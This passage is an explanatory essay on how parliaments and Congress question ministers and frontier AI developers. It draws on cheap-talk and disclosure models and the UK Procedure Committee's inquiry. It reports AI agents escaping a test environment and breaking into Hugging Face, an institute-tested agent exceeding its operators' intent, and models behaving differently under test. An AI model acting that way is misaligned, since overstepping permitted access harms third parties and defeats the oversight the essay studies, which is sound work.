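# Can legislatures oversee governments and frontier AI through questions and hearings?

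## What legislatures can ask and why they depend on those who answer

Legislative oversight is a legislature's effort to learn what those in power are doing and to change it where needed. Members question ministers, call witnesses before committees, ask for documents and publish reports on what they find. Nearly all of this depends on information that others hold. This is especially a problem for a committee that wants to know whether an AI system is safe, because almost everyone who has tested the system or watched it fail works for the company that built it or for the government the committee is questioning. Most of what the committee learns about a respondent (the minister, official or company that must answer) therefore comes from that respondent.

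Political scientists call it an information asymmetry when the respondent knows something relevant that the questioner does not. The problem is much older than AI. Martin's *Parliamentary Questions and Open Government*, which compares how parliaments question ministers, describes legislatures in many countries as struggling to counter the informational advantage of the executive (the ministers or president, with the departments and agencies under them). With frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the executive may not know the answer either, because the companies that develop the models run most of the tests and keep most of the results.

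### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks with software tools and little supervision.) Hugging Face detected the intrusion and reported on 16 July, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that an autonomous agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it did not know which model was behind the agent. It had already gone to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own, one of them an unreleased research prototype. At the end of July, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, still could not establish when OpenAI had realised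 that its models were responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI revealed in its technical report that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, that staff on call had let the evaluation continue, and that an internal team had seen agents overstepping their limits about a month before the alert. Sabin (2026) led with this new information in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*.

For almost six weeks, a legislator with full power to question OpenAI would have had no particular reason to ask about May or June. The developer's information advantage therefore affects which questions legislators ask as well as the answers they get. The first public report came from the victim, which had its own alarms and logs. If a failure stayed inside a developer's network, no second party would have such records.

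### Four instruments

A written question is a question from a member of a legislature to a minister, who answers in writing for publication. According to Martin, parliamentary staff usually check that the question follows the rules and send it to the department, where civil servants draft a reply. A senior official or sometimes the minister reviews the draft, and the answer goes to the member and into the official record. The minister named on the answer may therefore have had little to do with it. On 2 January 2026, a British member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. In its reply of 14 January, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces, the government began by declining to give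 a "running commentary" on models under test.

Ministers answer oral questions on the spot in the chamber. In the House of Commons on 20 May 2026, a member asked what contact the government had with frontier AI companies, particularly Anthropic, given how good their models had become at finding software vulnerabilities. The transcript on Westminster Brief shows the minister replying that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and with Anthropic over its Mythos model. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister volunteered that the institute had also had early access to Fable, another Anthropic model, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This was the same kind of information that the January question concerned, and the government decided when to release it. The answers do not contradict each other, because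 the January question may have been about different models.

A hearing is a committee session at which members question witnesses, usually in public. In the Commons, most hearings are held by select committees, which are permanent committees that each examine a department or a subject. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the witnesses for a hearing on 13 October 2026. Four researchers, including former employees of the developers, appeared at two o'clock, followed at three by representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at four by the director of the AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants. The researchers came first so that members could put the former employees' evidence to the companies within the hour.

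An inquiry is a committee's investigation of one subject, combining hearings, documents and a report. The October hearing opened one. In *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to keep the inquiry open as individual pieces of work concluded, to test the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence, and to return to unanswered questions. The committee published the inquiry's first product, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), five weeks after the hearing. It identifies ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety, including the lack of any statutory power to access models and of any duty to report incidents.

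### Ministers inside the legislature and outside it

In a parliamentary system the government stays in office only while the legislature supports it, so the governing party or coalition usually has a majority. British ministers sit in Parliament and take turns to answer for their departments in the Commons, and the Prime Minister answers questions for half an hour every Wednesday. Many continental European countries, however, forbid ministers to be legislators, as Martin points out. Ministers who are not members typically come to the chamber only to answer questions.

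Members of such a parliament get regular access to the people in charge, but many have mixed motives because they want the government to succeed. At Prime Minister's Questions, the governing party's own members tend to ask friendly questions. Seven of the eleven members of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee belong to Labour, as does Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. Party loyalty evidently leaves room for criticism, since the committee published the list of ten gaps. Still, a government with a majority can take no action on a critical report, and the committee cannot make it legislate.

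In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately, the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, and a president may face hostile majorities in both chambers. Congress has no question time or system of written questions, the notable exception in Martin's survey. Its members rely on committee hearings, letters, and laws that require agencies to report. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for members and their staff, quotes a 1946 law directing committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies, and for that purpose to study the reports and data that the agencies submit. Committees were therefore expected to rely on information from the agencies they oversaw.

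That law and the manual's more modern definitions, which extend oversight to programmes still under way, concern federal agencies and so do not cover AI developers. However, the Congressional Research Service adds that the manual's lessons apply broadly to Congress's oversight of private companies, and American legislators have gone to the developers directly. On 10 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. On the same day Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, called on the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information needed to assess its models, as ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Both parties may have pressed the company at once partly because it has no seats in the chamber for either to defend.

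### Who answers, and what they owe

Ministers in a parliamentary system have the strongest duty to answer. They must appear, reply, and stand by what they said on the public record. Law or the rules of public administration may forbid outright lies, but the officials who draft answers can still be "economical with the truth", in the phrase Martin uses. Ministers also answer committees, in person and by letter. Narayan and two colleagues gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee on 8 July 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). But a minister can meet the duty to reply while telling the committee very little. In September the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied within a week, confirming that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on the subject and enclosing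 an article he had already published in *The Times*.

Ministers also answer questions about frontier AI from second-hand information. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee on science and technology, wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the Hugging Face incident. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked, among other things, how confident the government was that developers were testing their models robustly enough before deployment. The people who could answer that from direct knowledge work for the developers. The minister relies on his officials, who draw on their own tests and what the companies have chosen to share.

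Committees can also question public bodies such as the AI Security Institute. The institute is part of the government, and by British convention civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so a committee that questions its director is to some extent questioning the minister again. The institute is also a committee's most obvious source of expertise independent of the companies, but on 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to the House on the same day, Narayan (2026) acknowledged that the institute had reported an incident of its own, in which an agent under test acted beyond what its operators intended. The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results. Members who had hoped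 to use the institute as a check on the developers now had reason to question it as well.

Private developers have the least obligation to answer a legislature. Members cannot put parliamentary questions to them, and although legislatures have legal powers to compel witnesses and papers, a British committee would have trouble using them on a company abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the firms behind the leading models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Its members therefore invited four companies to appear. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) includes, among the members' possible questions, whether the firms would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, including evidence that human control may be failing. All four companies sent a witness,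 but three of the four witnesses held policy posts, so members who wanted to know about a particular test were probably not talking to anyone who had run it.

OpenAI's response to the two senators was even less substantial. A spokesman told ABC News that the company had investigated extensively and already published a detailed report.

Former employees are a separate group, and they can narrow the gap because they have worked inside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, told the October hearing that he had felt pressure to soften his public statements and that some internal research and forecasts had been blocked from publication (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). If he is right, the published record understates what the company knows. But members had no copy of the unpublished work to compare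 with his account, and former employees' knowledge goes out of date. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher on the panel, conceded that the company's culture may have changed since he left in late 2024.

### Four tests of meaningful oversight

Any of these exchanges can look like scrutiny and achieve nothing. Oversight is meaningful to the extent that it passes four tests:

1. The respondent answers the question.
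2. The answer is true.
3. The legislature can tell that it is true.
4. Something changes as a result.

Answer quality, meaning how far a reply addresses the question asked, has to be judged separately from truth. A full and direct reply can be wrong, while the January reply about access to models opened with a refusal but contained nothing obviously false.

A statement can be accurate and still give an incomplete picture. In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That may well be accurate, but a reader in July would have thought the company more vigilant than a reader in late August, who also knew about the alert in June.

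With frontier AI, the hardest requirement is usually that the legislature can tell whether an answer is true. In his September statement, Narayan assured the House that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He may be right, but he offered no evidence, and members without access to the test environments could not check his claim. The Hugging Face case was easier to check than usual because two organisations held separate records of the same events. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the agent's actions, and outsiders could compare its account with OpenAI's. Auditors can often check a minister's description of a spending programme against the accounts, but when a developer evaluates an unreleased model, it may hold the only records.

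It is easier to see that something changed than to show that oversight caused it. OpenAI had deactivated the research prototype by 28 July, more than five weeks before Onwurah's letter and six before the senators' letters, so none of those letters could have prompted the decision. The AI Security Institute likewise stopped its own tests when it detected the problem. Members of the British inquiry have set themselves a stricter standard by promising to track their recommendations and look for changes in policy and business practice. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's announcement, Byrne says senior officials admitted at the October hearing that the government had still not decided how or when it would act. If ministers do legislate, the committee can claim some of the credit, although the summer's incidents might have led them to legislate anyway.

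## When an answer from a better-informed respondent carries information

An answer carries information if it gives the questioner a reason to revise her beliefs about the facts. A developer with a dangerous model may well tell a committee that the model is safe, just as a developer with a safe model would, and in that case the committee learns nothing from the statement. Since the early 1980s, economists and political scientists have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do, to work out when it is worth questioning someone who knows more and wants something different. Their models show what an answer's credibility depends on, though they leave out most of what happens in a real hearing, and some of their assumptions fit frontier AI badly.

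### Answers that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the hardest case, which economists call cheap talk: the respondent can say anything without penalty, and the questioner cannot check it. Suppose the risk from an AI model is a number between 0 and 1, and the committee considers every value equally likely. The developer knows the number. The committee hears the developer's answer and decides how strictly to regulate, and it wants the strictness to match the risk. The developer wants the committee to act as if the risk were lower by an amount b. If the risk is 0.60 and b is 0.05, the developer wants the committee to regulate as if the risk were 0.55. The committee knows b, and both sides agree that riskier models need stricter rules.

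The developer would not report its exact risk honestly. If the committee took every number at face value, a developer with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. If the committee corrected for this by adding 0.05, the developer would subtract 0.10 from its true risk, and so on.

Vaguer answers can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low", "medium" or "high", each answer covers a range of risks, and the committee reacts to each by assuming the midpoint of its range. The answers are credible if a developer exactly on the border between two ranges is indifferent between the two answers. Developers just to either side of the border then prefer the answer for their own range, so nobody gains by misreporting.

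With b = 0.05, the borders fall at about 0.53 and 0.87. The committee treats "low" as 0.27 and "medium" as 0.70. A developer at the first border wants to be treated as 0.48, halfway between those two values.

If the border is t, the range below it has length L and the range above it has length U, then the two midpoints are t − L/2 and t + U/2, and their average is t + (U − L)/4. The developer at the border wants to be treated as t − b, so the average has to equal t − b, which gives L = U + 4b. In general, then, each range is 4b longer than the one above it. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture reaches the same result for an adviser who wants the number to look higher, so the ranges get longer going up instead of down.

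Now suppose there are N possible answers and the top range has length d. The lengths are d, d + 4b, d + 8b and so on, and they have to add up to 1:

Nd + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

Since d must be positive, N answers are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1. With b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three answers and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. Two answers require 4b < 1, so when b is 0.25 or more, no answer is informative and the committee should ignore the one it gets.

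| Gap in interests (b) | Most answers possible | Risks covered by the lowest answer | Reduction in the committee's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0 to 0.26 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.70 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0 to 0.90 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

Even coarse answers can be very informative. When b is 0.05, an answer chosen from just three words removes about four fifths of the committee's error. "Low" covers more than half the scale, while "high" covers only the top 0.13, so an admission ("high") is much more precise than a reassurance ("low"). Members could therefore take the senior officials' admission of indecision at the October hearing nearly at face value, but Narayan's assurance about existing security practice is compatible with a much wider range of facts.

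Sobel and Crawford also show that, before the respondent learns the facts, both sides expect to do best in the stable outcome with the largest possible number of different answers. A developer thus gains on average from being believed. But there is always another stable outcome, which game theorists call babbling, where the committee ignores every answer and so the developer has no reason to say anything useful.

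The assumption that the committee knows b is probably the least realistic. A minister may privately want stricter rules than the cabinet will accept, and a company's policy team may want something different from its researchers. The committee in the model also has no information of its own. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the questioner an imperfect independent signal and found that the respondent's answers can become less informative as a result. A committee that does its own research may still be better off, but it cannot assume that the answers it gets will stay as informative.

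### Evidence that the respondent could show

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where respondents can lie without penalty, to disclosure by respondents who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Providing a test report with its underlying logs is close to the second case, in which a respondent's decision to withhold evidence can itself be informative.

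In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains why with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If he says there are at least six, there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the box is empty. The same applies to a developer with a safety score out of 100. A developer with 100 publishes it. Silence then implies 99 or less, so a developer with 99 publishes too, and so on down the scale until only the worst score is left to hide. Economists call this unravelling.

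Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman. He called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", meaning that the buyer assumes anything withheld is very unfavourable. Milgrom noted that the buyer must be able to verify both the facts the salesman reports and his claim to have reported everything he knows.

That second requirement tends to fail. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers company managers who may or may not have private information. If outsiders do not know whether a manager has any, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

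*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a formula for how much this hides. Suppose that safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that there is a one-in-four chance that the developer never ran the test. The developer then publishes any score above one third and hides the rest. A committee that understands the situation and hears nothing faces two equally likely cases. Either no test exists (probability 1/4), and the expected score is the overall average of 1/2, or the developer has a score in the bottom third (probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4), where the average is 1/6. The committee therefore estimates the score at 1/3, and a developer with exactly that score neither gains nor loses by publishing.

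In this example, half of the developers who stay silent are hiding a bad result. Even if the chance that no test exists falls to 5 per cent, developers can still hide roughly the worst 18 per cent of scores.

This suggests that a committee asking about unpublished model tests should first establish that a test took place, on what date and on which model. The respondent can then no longer appear to have no result to give, so refusing to give it looks much worse. When asked whether the test took place, a developer that has run it also can't just leave it unmentioned. It has to admit the test, deny it falsely or openly decline to answer.

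Respondents can avoid revealing anything by refusing to answer in every case, because then no single refusal carries information. But a policy like the British government's refusal to comment on models under test hides bad news only if ministers also follow it when the news is good. Each exception, such as the minister's remark in June about early access to Fable, gives members a little more reason to ask why ministers are silent about other models.

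Time constraints give respondents another advantage. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the salesman will show the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run 20 tests with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a hearing leaves time for three, the developer will present three that average about 0.9, although all 20 average 0.5. Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts there are and discounts accordingly. A committee can do this only if it has asked how many tests the developer ran, and it would do better still to pick the three itself. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes such selection in AI markets, where suppliers can highlight good benchmark results and under-report limitations and safety risks. It also notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice.

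A respondent can also have innocent reasons for staying silent. A developer might withhold a good result because the details would help attackers or competitors. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, only the respondent knows how much disclosure would hurt it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is withholding a result because disclosure would be harmful or because the result is bad. A committee can weaken this excuse by offering to receive the result in private. Private receipt has a drawback, though, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out for outside reviews of developers. If the findings stay private, outsiders cannot judge the conclusions and the developer faces no public pressure to act on them.

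A legal duty to disclose bad news changes what silence means. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) studies companies that risk lawsuits for withholding bad news. That risk discourages them from announcing good news, and, as the title suggests, investors can read silence as a good sign. That reading depends on the threat of punishment. Britain has no duty to report AI incidents, so a British committee has little reason to feel reassured when a developer hasn't reported any.

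### When honesty pays

Suppose the respondent can lie but may be caught. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) calculate the expected penalty for lying by multiplying the chance of being caught, the chance that someone who is caught will be punished, and the size of the punishment. The respondent is better off telling the truth when this expected penalty exceeds the gain from lying.

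Suppose a false reassurance is worth £10 million to a developer because it avoids a product delay. The chance of detection is 20 per cent, the chance of punishment after detection is 50 per cent, and the penalty is £60 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × £60 million, or £6 million, so the developer gains by lying. If the committee finds a second source of evidence and the chance of detection rises to 40 per cent, the expected penalty becomes £12 million, which is more than the lie is worth. Without that second source, the penalty would have to exceed £100 million to deter the lie. If nobody can check the answer, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough.

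Lupia and McCubbins consider the chance of detection especially hard to secure. It was unusually high in the Hugging Face case because the victim had logs, but it might be close to zero for an incident that stays on one company's servers. A penalty is easier to secure, since it can include damage to a reputation as well as a legislature's formal sanctions.

A respondent may still lie when the expected penalty is positive. According to Lupia and McCubbins, the questioner can infer that either the answer is true or the respondent thought lying was worth the expected penalty. If that penalty is £12 million, a developer will tell the truth when concealment is worth less than that to it, but may lie about a fault that would cost it £200 million. Penalties therefore make answers more reliable on routine matters than on the most serious ones, where a committee on AI safety most needs to trust them.

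The penalties also apply only to lies. A respondent who fears punishment for a false statement can usually give an incomplete one instead, and the committee must again interpret what the respondent left out.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways a legislature can detect problems at an agency. In a police patrol, legislators inspect the agency's work on their own initiative. In a fire-alarm system, they rely on people affected by the agency to alert them. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators will tend to favour alarms, because others then spend the time and money needed to watch the agency, and that a legislature with few patrols is not necessarily neglecting its job.

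The difficulty is that anyone who can raise an alarm can raise a false one. A rival might exaggerate a fault, and an ally might say that all is well. Lupia and McCubbins therefore built a model in which an informed party tells a legislature that a proposal is better or worse than the existing policy. A third party may then reveal the truth, and the legislature can also pay to investigate before it decides. They found four conditions that help the legislature to learn from the alarm:

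- The informant faces a penalty for lying.
- Someone with knowledge of the facts has taken a visible and costly action.
- The informant and the legislature want similar outcomes.
- Someone else may verify the claim.

Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is essential, and none is enough on its own. If all four are absent, the legislature learns nothing. Lupia and McCubbins also count an agency's report on itself as an alarm, so the conditions apply equally to a minister or a developer answering questions about their own conduct.

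Hugging Face largely met these conditions in July. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and a false report could have had consequences. It also admitted publicly that an intruder had reached its internal data, which a hosting company would have little reason to invent because the admission is embarrassing. Its interest in stopping such intrusions was close to that of any legislator, and OpenAI confirmed the central fact within five days.

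Legislators can also create some of these conditions. Lupia and McCubbins recommend bringing in informants who disagree, since each will be wary of making a claim that the other can discredit. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee did something like this in October when it heard former employees an hour before the companies. Putting four rival developers on one panel is less certain to work. They might readily correct each other on whose safety testing is best, but if all four would rather not have a duty to report incidents, none has much reason to contradict the others about how burdensome that duty would be. Lupia and McCubbins also warn against relying only on informants who seem to share one's views, because people can be misled by those they trust.

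An alarm works only if it reaches someone outside the organization. OpenAI's alert in June reached only its own staff. Users will notice when an AI model gives bad advice, but they cannot see a failure in an internal test. Incident reports and whistleblowers can reveal some of these failures. Even so, alarms usually come after harm has occurred. That delay is tolerable when the harm is small and frequent, but much less so when it might be rare and severe.

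Those are reasons to patrol more than the 1984 argument would suggest. A legislature might patrol by asking every developer the same questions at fixed intervals. Committees lack the access and skills to inspect the models themselves. The AI Security Institute has both and does inspect models, but it does so for the government and with the developers' permission.

Lupia and McCubbins conclude that a legislature has in effect abdicated when patrols take too many resources and it cannot believe any alarm. Britain has no statutory power to access models, so its patrols depend on developers' goodwill. Parliament also lacks an important source of alarms because developers have no duty to report incidents. Parliament is therefore closer to abdicating oversight of frontier AI than the number of its hearings suggests.

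### What a hearing tells the rest of the chamber

Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) argue in *Information and Congressional Hearings* that a hearing can inform the floor, meaning the full chamber that votes on legislation, even if the committee learns nothing from it. Their argument requires that hearings take time or other resources to hold and produce at least some real evidence. Under those conditions, hearings can be more than theatre even when committee members have made up their minds beforehand, as they often appear to have.

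In a made-up example, a committee wants a strict AI law whatever the facts are, so the chamber discounts its recommendation. Winning the chamber over is worth 10 to the committee, and the time and effort of a hearing are equivalent to a loss of 2. If the evidence for the law is strong, a hearing will persuade the chamber 80 per cent of the time, and the committee expects to gain 8 − 2 = 6. If the evidence is weak, a hearing will succeed 10 per cent of the time, and the committee expects to lose 1. It therefore holds a hearing only when it believes the evidence is strong, and other members can infer that belief from the hearing before any witness has spoken. The committee also has a reason to study the subject first, since otherwise it would not know whether a hearing was worthwhile.

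It matters that this works for committees with extreme views, because members with extreme views do a good deal of the questioning. Napolio and Rezaee (2023), in *Extremists and Participation in Congressional Oversight Hearings*, measured how much members of Congress spoke in hearings and found that more extreme members took part in more oversight.

The argument weakens if committees give up little by holding hearings. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* says that models of this kind greatly simplify the politics inside a committee, and it accounts for the chair's power over witness selection and what members gain by posturing. When the largest AI companies appear on camera, a committee might want the hearing for the publicity even if it expected to learn nothing, so other members should infer less from the decision to hold it. They can still learn from the evidence, particularly if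 the chair has invited witnesses who might damage the committee's case.

### When the respondent does not know either

The models of cheap talk and alarms assume that the respondent knows the answer. In Dye's model, some respondents don't know it, but only by chance. A frontier AI developer may not know the answer because it decided not to find out.

*Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) studies an adviser who must spend resources to gather information before giving advice, and proves that she always passes on everything she has learned. She does so because information she would later want to withhold is not worth gathering in the first place. A developer in the same position can answer every question candidly and truthfully say it has no evidence of a dangerous capability, because it never ran the test that would reveal one. Treating the lack of disclosure as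 a sign of guilt would be unfair, and penalties for lying would not apply. A committee therefore has to ask which tests the developer considered but did not run, and why. A legal requirement to run particular tests would go further, because the developer could no longer avoid learning the results or use its ignorance as an excuse.

A developer questions its model much as a committee questions the developer. Even a developer that tests thoroughly and reports honestly can be wrong, because the model may behave differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that tests should allow for this. It suggests that the economics of monitoring can help, but that evaluating AI will probably differ from other kinds of evaluation in ways that need separate study.

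A witness in that position ought to admit to being unsure, but many will not. In Backus and Little's (2020) analysis, *I Don't Know*, experts who care about looking competent are reluctant to admit ignorance even when someone can later check their predictions, presumably because a guess might turn out to be right. Backus and Little propose checking instead whether anyone could have answered the question. A good expert can recognise an unanswerable question and safely say so, so answering one with confidence exposes a bluffer.

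Committees can apply this before a hearing. Take Onwurah's question to Narayan about whether developers test their models robustly enough. Her committee could first ask independent researchers whether any existing method shows if testing is robust enough, and what a person would need to have seen to judge. If they reply that no method does, the committee should think less of a minister or developer who answers confidently, and should treat "we do not know" as the competent reply.

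## Choosing between written questions, oral questions, hearings and records requests

A member of the UK Parliament who wants to know whether the government has tested a particular AI model can put a written question to a minister, try to ask an oral question in the chamber, or raise the matter at a committee hearing. The member can also request the records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOI), which gives everyone a right to information that public authorities hold, unless an exemption applies. Most of the table's figures for written questions and FOI requests come from *When MPs/Peers should use FOI rather than Parliamentary Questions*, a guide by mySociety, a civic charity that republishes both.

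| | Written question | Oral question | Committee hearing | FOI request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | MPs and peers | MPs and peers who get a slot | Members of the committee | Anyone |
| Who answers | Ministers | Ministers | Ministers, officials and outside witnesses, including companies | Any public authority |
| Time to an answer | 3 sitting days if urgent ("named day"), otherwise about 7 working days | Seconds, once the member has a slot | Whenever the committee can arrange it | 20 working days |
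| Detail | Facts and some new analysis, up to £850 of staff time | What the minister knows or has in a briefing | What the witness knows, plus any papers sent later | Existing records, up to £600 of staff time in central government |
| Follow-up | Another question and another wait | One supplementary at most | Immediate and repeated | Another request and another wait |
| Cost of refusing | A poor answer on the published record | Embarrassment in the chamber | Embarrassment in public, sometimes formal sanctions | The authority must cite an exemption and may have to defend it |
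| Appeal | None | None | None, but the committee can recall the witness | Internal review, then the Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |

Written questions appeal to most members mainly because somebody has to reply to them. Slots for oral questions are scarce, and the Commons allocates them by lottery. *Government backs overhaul of written parliamentary questions* (Self, 2026) reports that Ben Obese-Jecty, a Conservative MP, said he had won a slot for 3 of his last 87 oral questions.

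Written and oral questions also suit different purposes. Martin argues that ministers can often evade a general question in the chamber, but find it much harder to evade a specific written one about what the government has already done. But civil servants have days to draft a written answer that shows the minister in the best light, and the news may have moved on by the time it arrives. An oral question is better for getting a minister's position on a breaking story.

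A written question is usually answered faster than an FOI request, but a parliamentary recess can reverse that. The Commons rose for the summer on 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion, and returned on 1 September. The Table Office, where clerks check and process written questions, accepts them during a recess but sends them to departments only on a "printing day", usually the Friday before the House returns. Farrah Bhatti, who runs the office, explained this in the Procedure Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). A question submitted on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, would therefore have reached a minister on about 28 August. By then OpenAI had published its technical report, and the member would have wanted to ask something else. The reply to an FOI request sent on 22 July would have been due by about 20 August.

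### Why members ask

*Erskine May*, the standard guide to British parliamentary procedure, gives written questions two purposes, obtaining information and pressing for action. Members described several more to the Procedure Committee, which reviews the rules of the Commons. Alex Burghart, a Conservative frontbencher, said in April that the opposition mainly wants to know what ministers are doing and how they spend public money. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrats' chief whip, said that her colleagues also use questions to drive their campaigns. In a second session, transcribed in Beyond the Vote's *Procedure Committee* (2026), she added that backbenchers mostly ask on behalf of constituents.

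MPs also ask written questions for publicity. Ben Worthy, a political scientist who has studied how MPs use FOI, told the Procedure Committee in May that one of his interviewees called a written answer a "ready-made press release". Newspapers have also ranked MPs partly by how many questions they ask. Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, who speaks for the government on parliamentary business, described "a bit of a questions arms race" to the committee in June. He also recalled an old opposition trick of tabling as many questions as possible to tire ministers out.

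A member who asks questions to climb a league table gains just as much when the answer contains no information. An opposition member might even prefer such an answer, because a minister's refusal is newsworthy. The number of questions about AI is therefore a poor guide to how much Parliament has learned.

There is little research on what written questions achieve. *Parliament and Air Quality (2015-2020)*, an unsigned essay, sorted 848 British written questions about air pollution into six categories. It ranked the categories by how much they help hold the government to account, using a ranking from Michael Cole's 1999 work on questions about quasi-government (public bodies that operate at some distance from ministers). Questions about how departments spend money rank highest, followed by questions about whom ministers have met or consulted. Only 14 per cent of the air pollution questions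 were in these two categories, while 44 per cent asked for general statistics, which rank fourth. Cole thought statistics can provide a basis for closer scrutiny but do not by themselves hold a body to account for its decisions.

The essay classified only the questions, so it cannot show which ones drew useful answers. Its ranking also doesn't fit a technical agency well. "How many models did the AI Security Institute test last year, and how many before release?" would count as a request for statistics, yet a committee needs those numbers to account for selective reporting. A question about whom the minister met would rank two places higher but might produce only a list of names.

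### The Procedure Committee's inquiry

*Parliamentary questions*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly (McCaffrey, 2026), reports that members tabled just over 40,000 written questions in 2018. In 2025 they tabled 80,810. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, calculated an average of 296 questions per sitting day between 2010 and 2024, and 455 in the session that began in 2024. In its September report, the Procedure Committee (2026) put the average cost of an answer at £219 and the total for 2025 at £17.7 million.

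A few members account for much of the volume. In the 2024–26 session, ten MPs tabled 21 per cent of all questions. Over the summer recess of 2026, seven MPs submitted more than half of almost 6,500 questions, an average of more than 460 each. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence with the Table Office relating to Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026) reports from the clerks' letters that one member had submitted 2,866 questions in 2025 by the autumn. At the average cost per question, answering them would have required about £630,000.

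At the inquiry, Campbell suggested that the number of questions was lowering the quality of answers. Burghart and Chamberlain argued instead that poor answers were raising the number of questions, because members who receive a non-answer suspect that the department is hiding something and ask again. Chamberlain said that some colleagues now submit several short questions because they learn more that way than from one long one.

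There is some support for both accounts. Volume evidently matters, but so does how much a department cares about answering. In 2023–24, before the surge, the housing department answered 95 per cent of ordinary written questions within five working days. By April 2026 this had fallen to 76 per cent, and the minister blamed a 169 per cent rise in volume, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Chair to the Ministry of Housing* (2026). But the environment department managed only 60 per cent in 2023–24, while the health department, with more than twice as many questions, managed 85 per cent. Campbell himself said that some ministers answer 80 per cent of their questions on time while others in the same department struggle to reach 50.

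Burghart also attributed part of the rise to the many MPs elected in 2024, who were learning to use the system. The Hansard Society found no evidence that sessions just after an election usually bring more questions. This weakens his explanation, although an unusually large intake might still have had an effect.

All these percentages measure speed. The official standard, which the Procedure Committee monitors, is for departments to answer 85 per cent of questions on time. A department can meet it with prompt replies that tell the member nothing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which housed the AI Security Institute at the time, answered 313 of its 316 ordinary questions within five working days in 2023–24. The January 2026 reply about access to unreleased models came within a fortnight and opened by declining to comment. The Table Office has no authority over answers,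 and Bhatti could only suggest that dissatisfied members ask a more precise question or complain in the chamber. Members of the Dáil, Ireland's lower house, have a little more recourse. If they are dissatisfied with an answer, they can challenge it under the standing orders, and the minister must respond.

### Rules that stop a question

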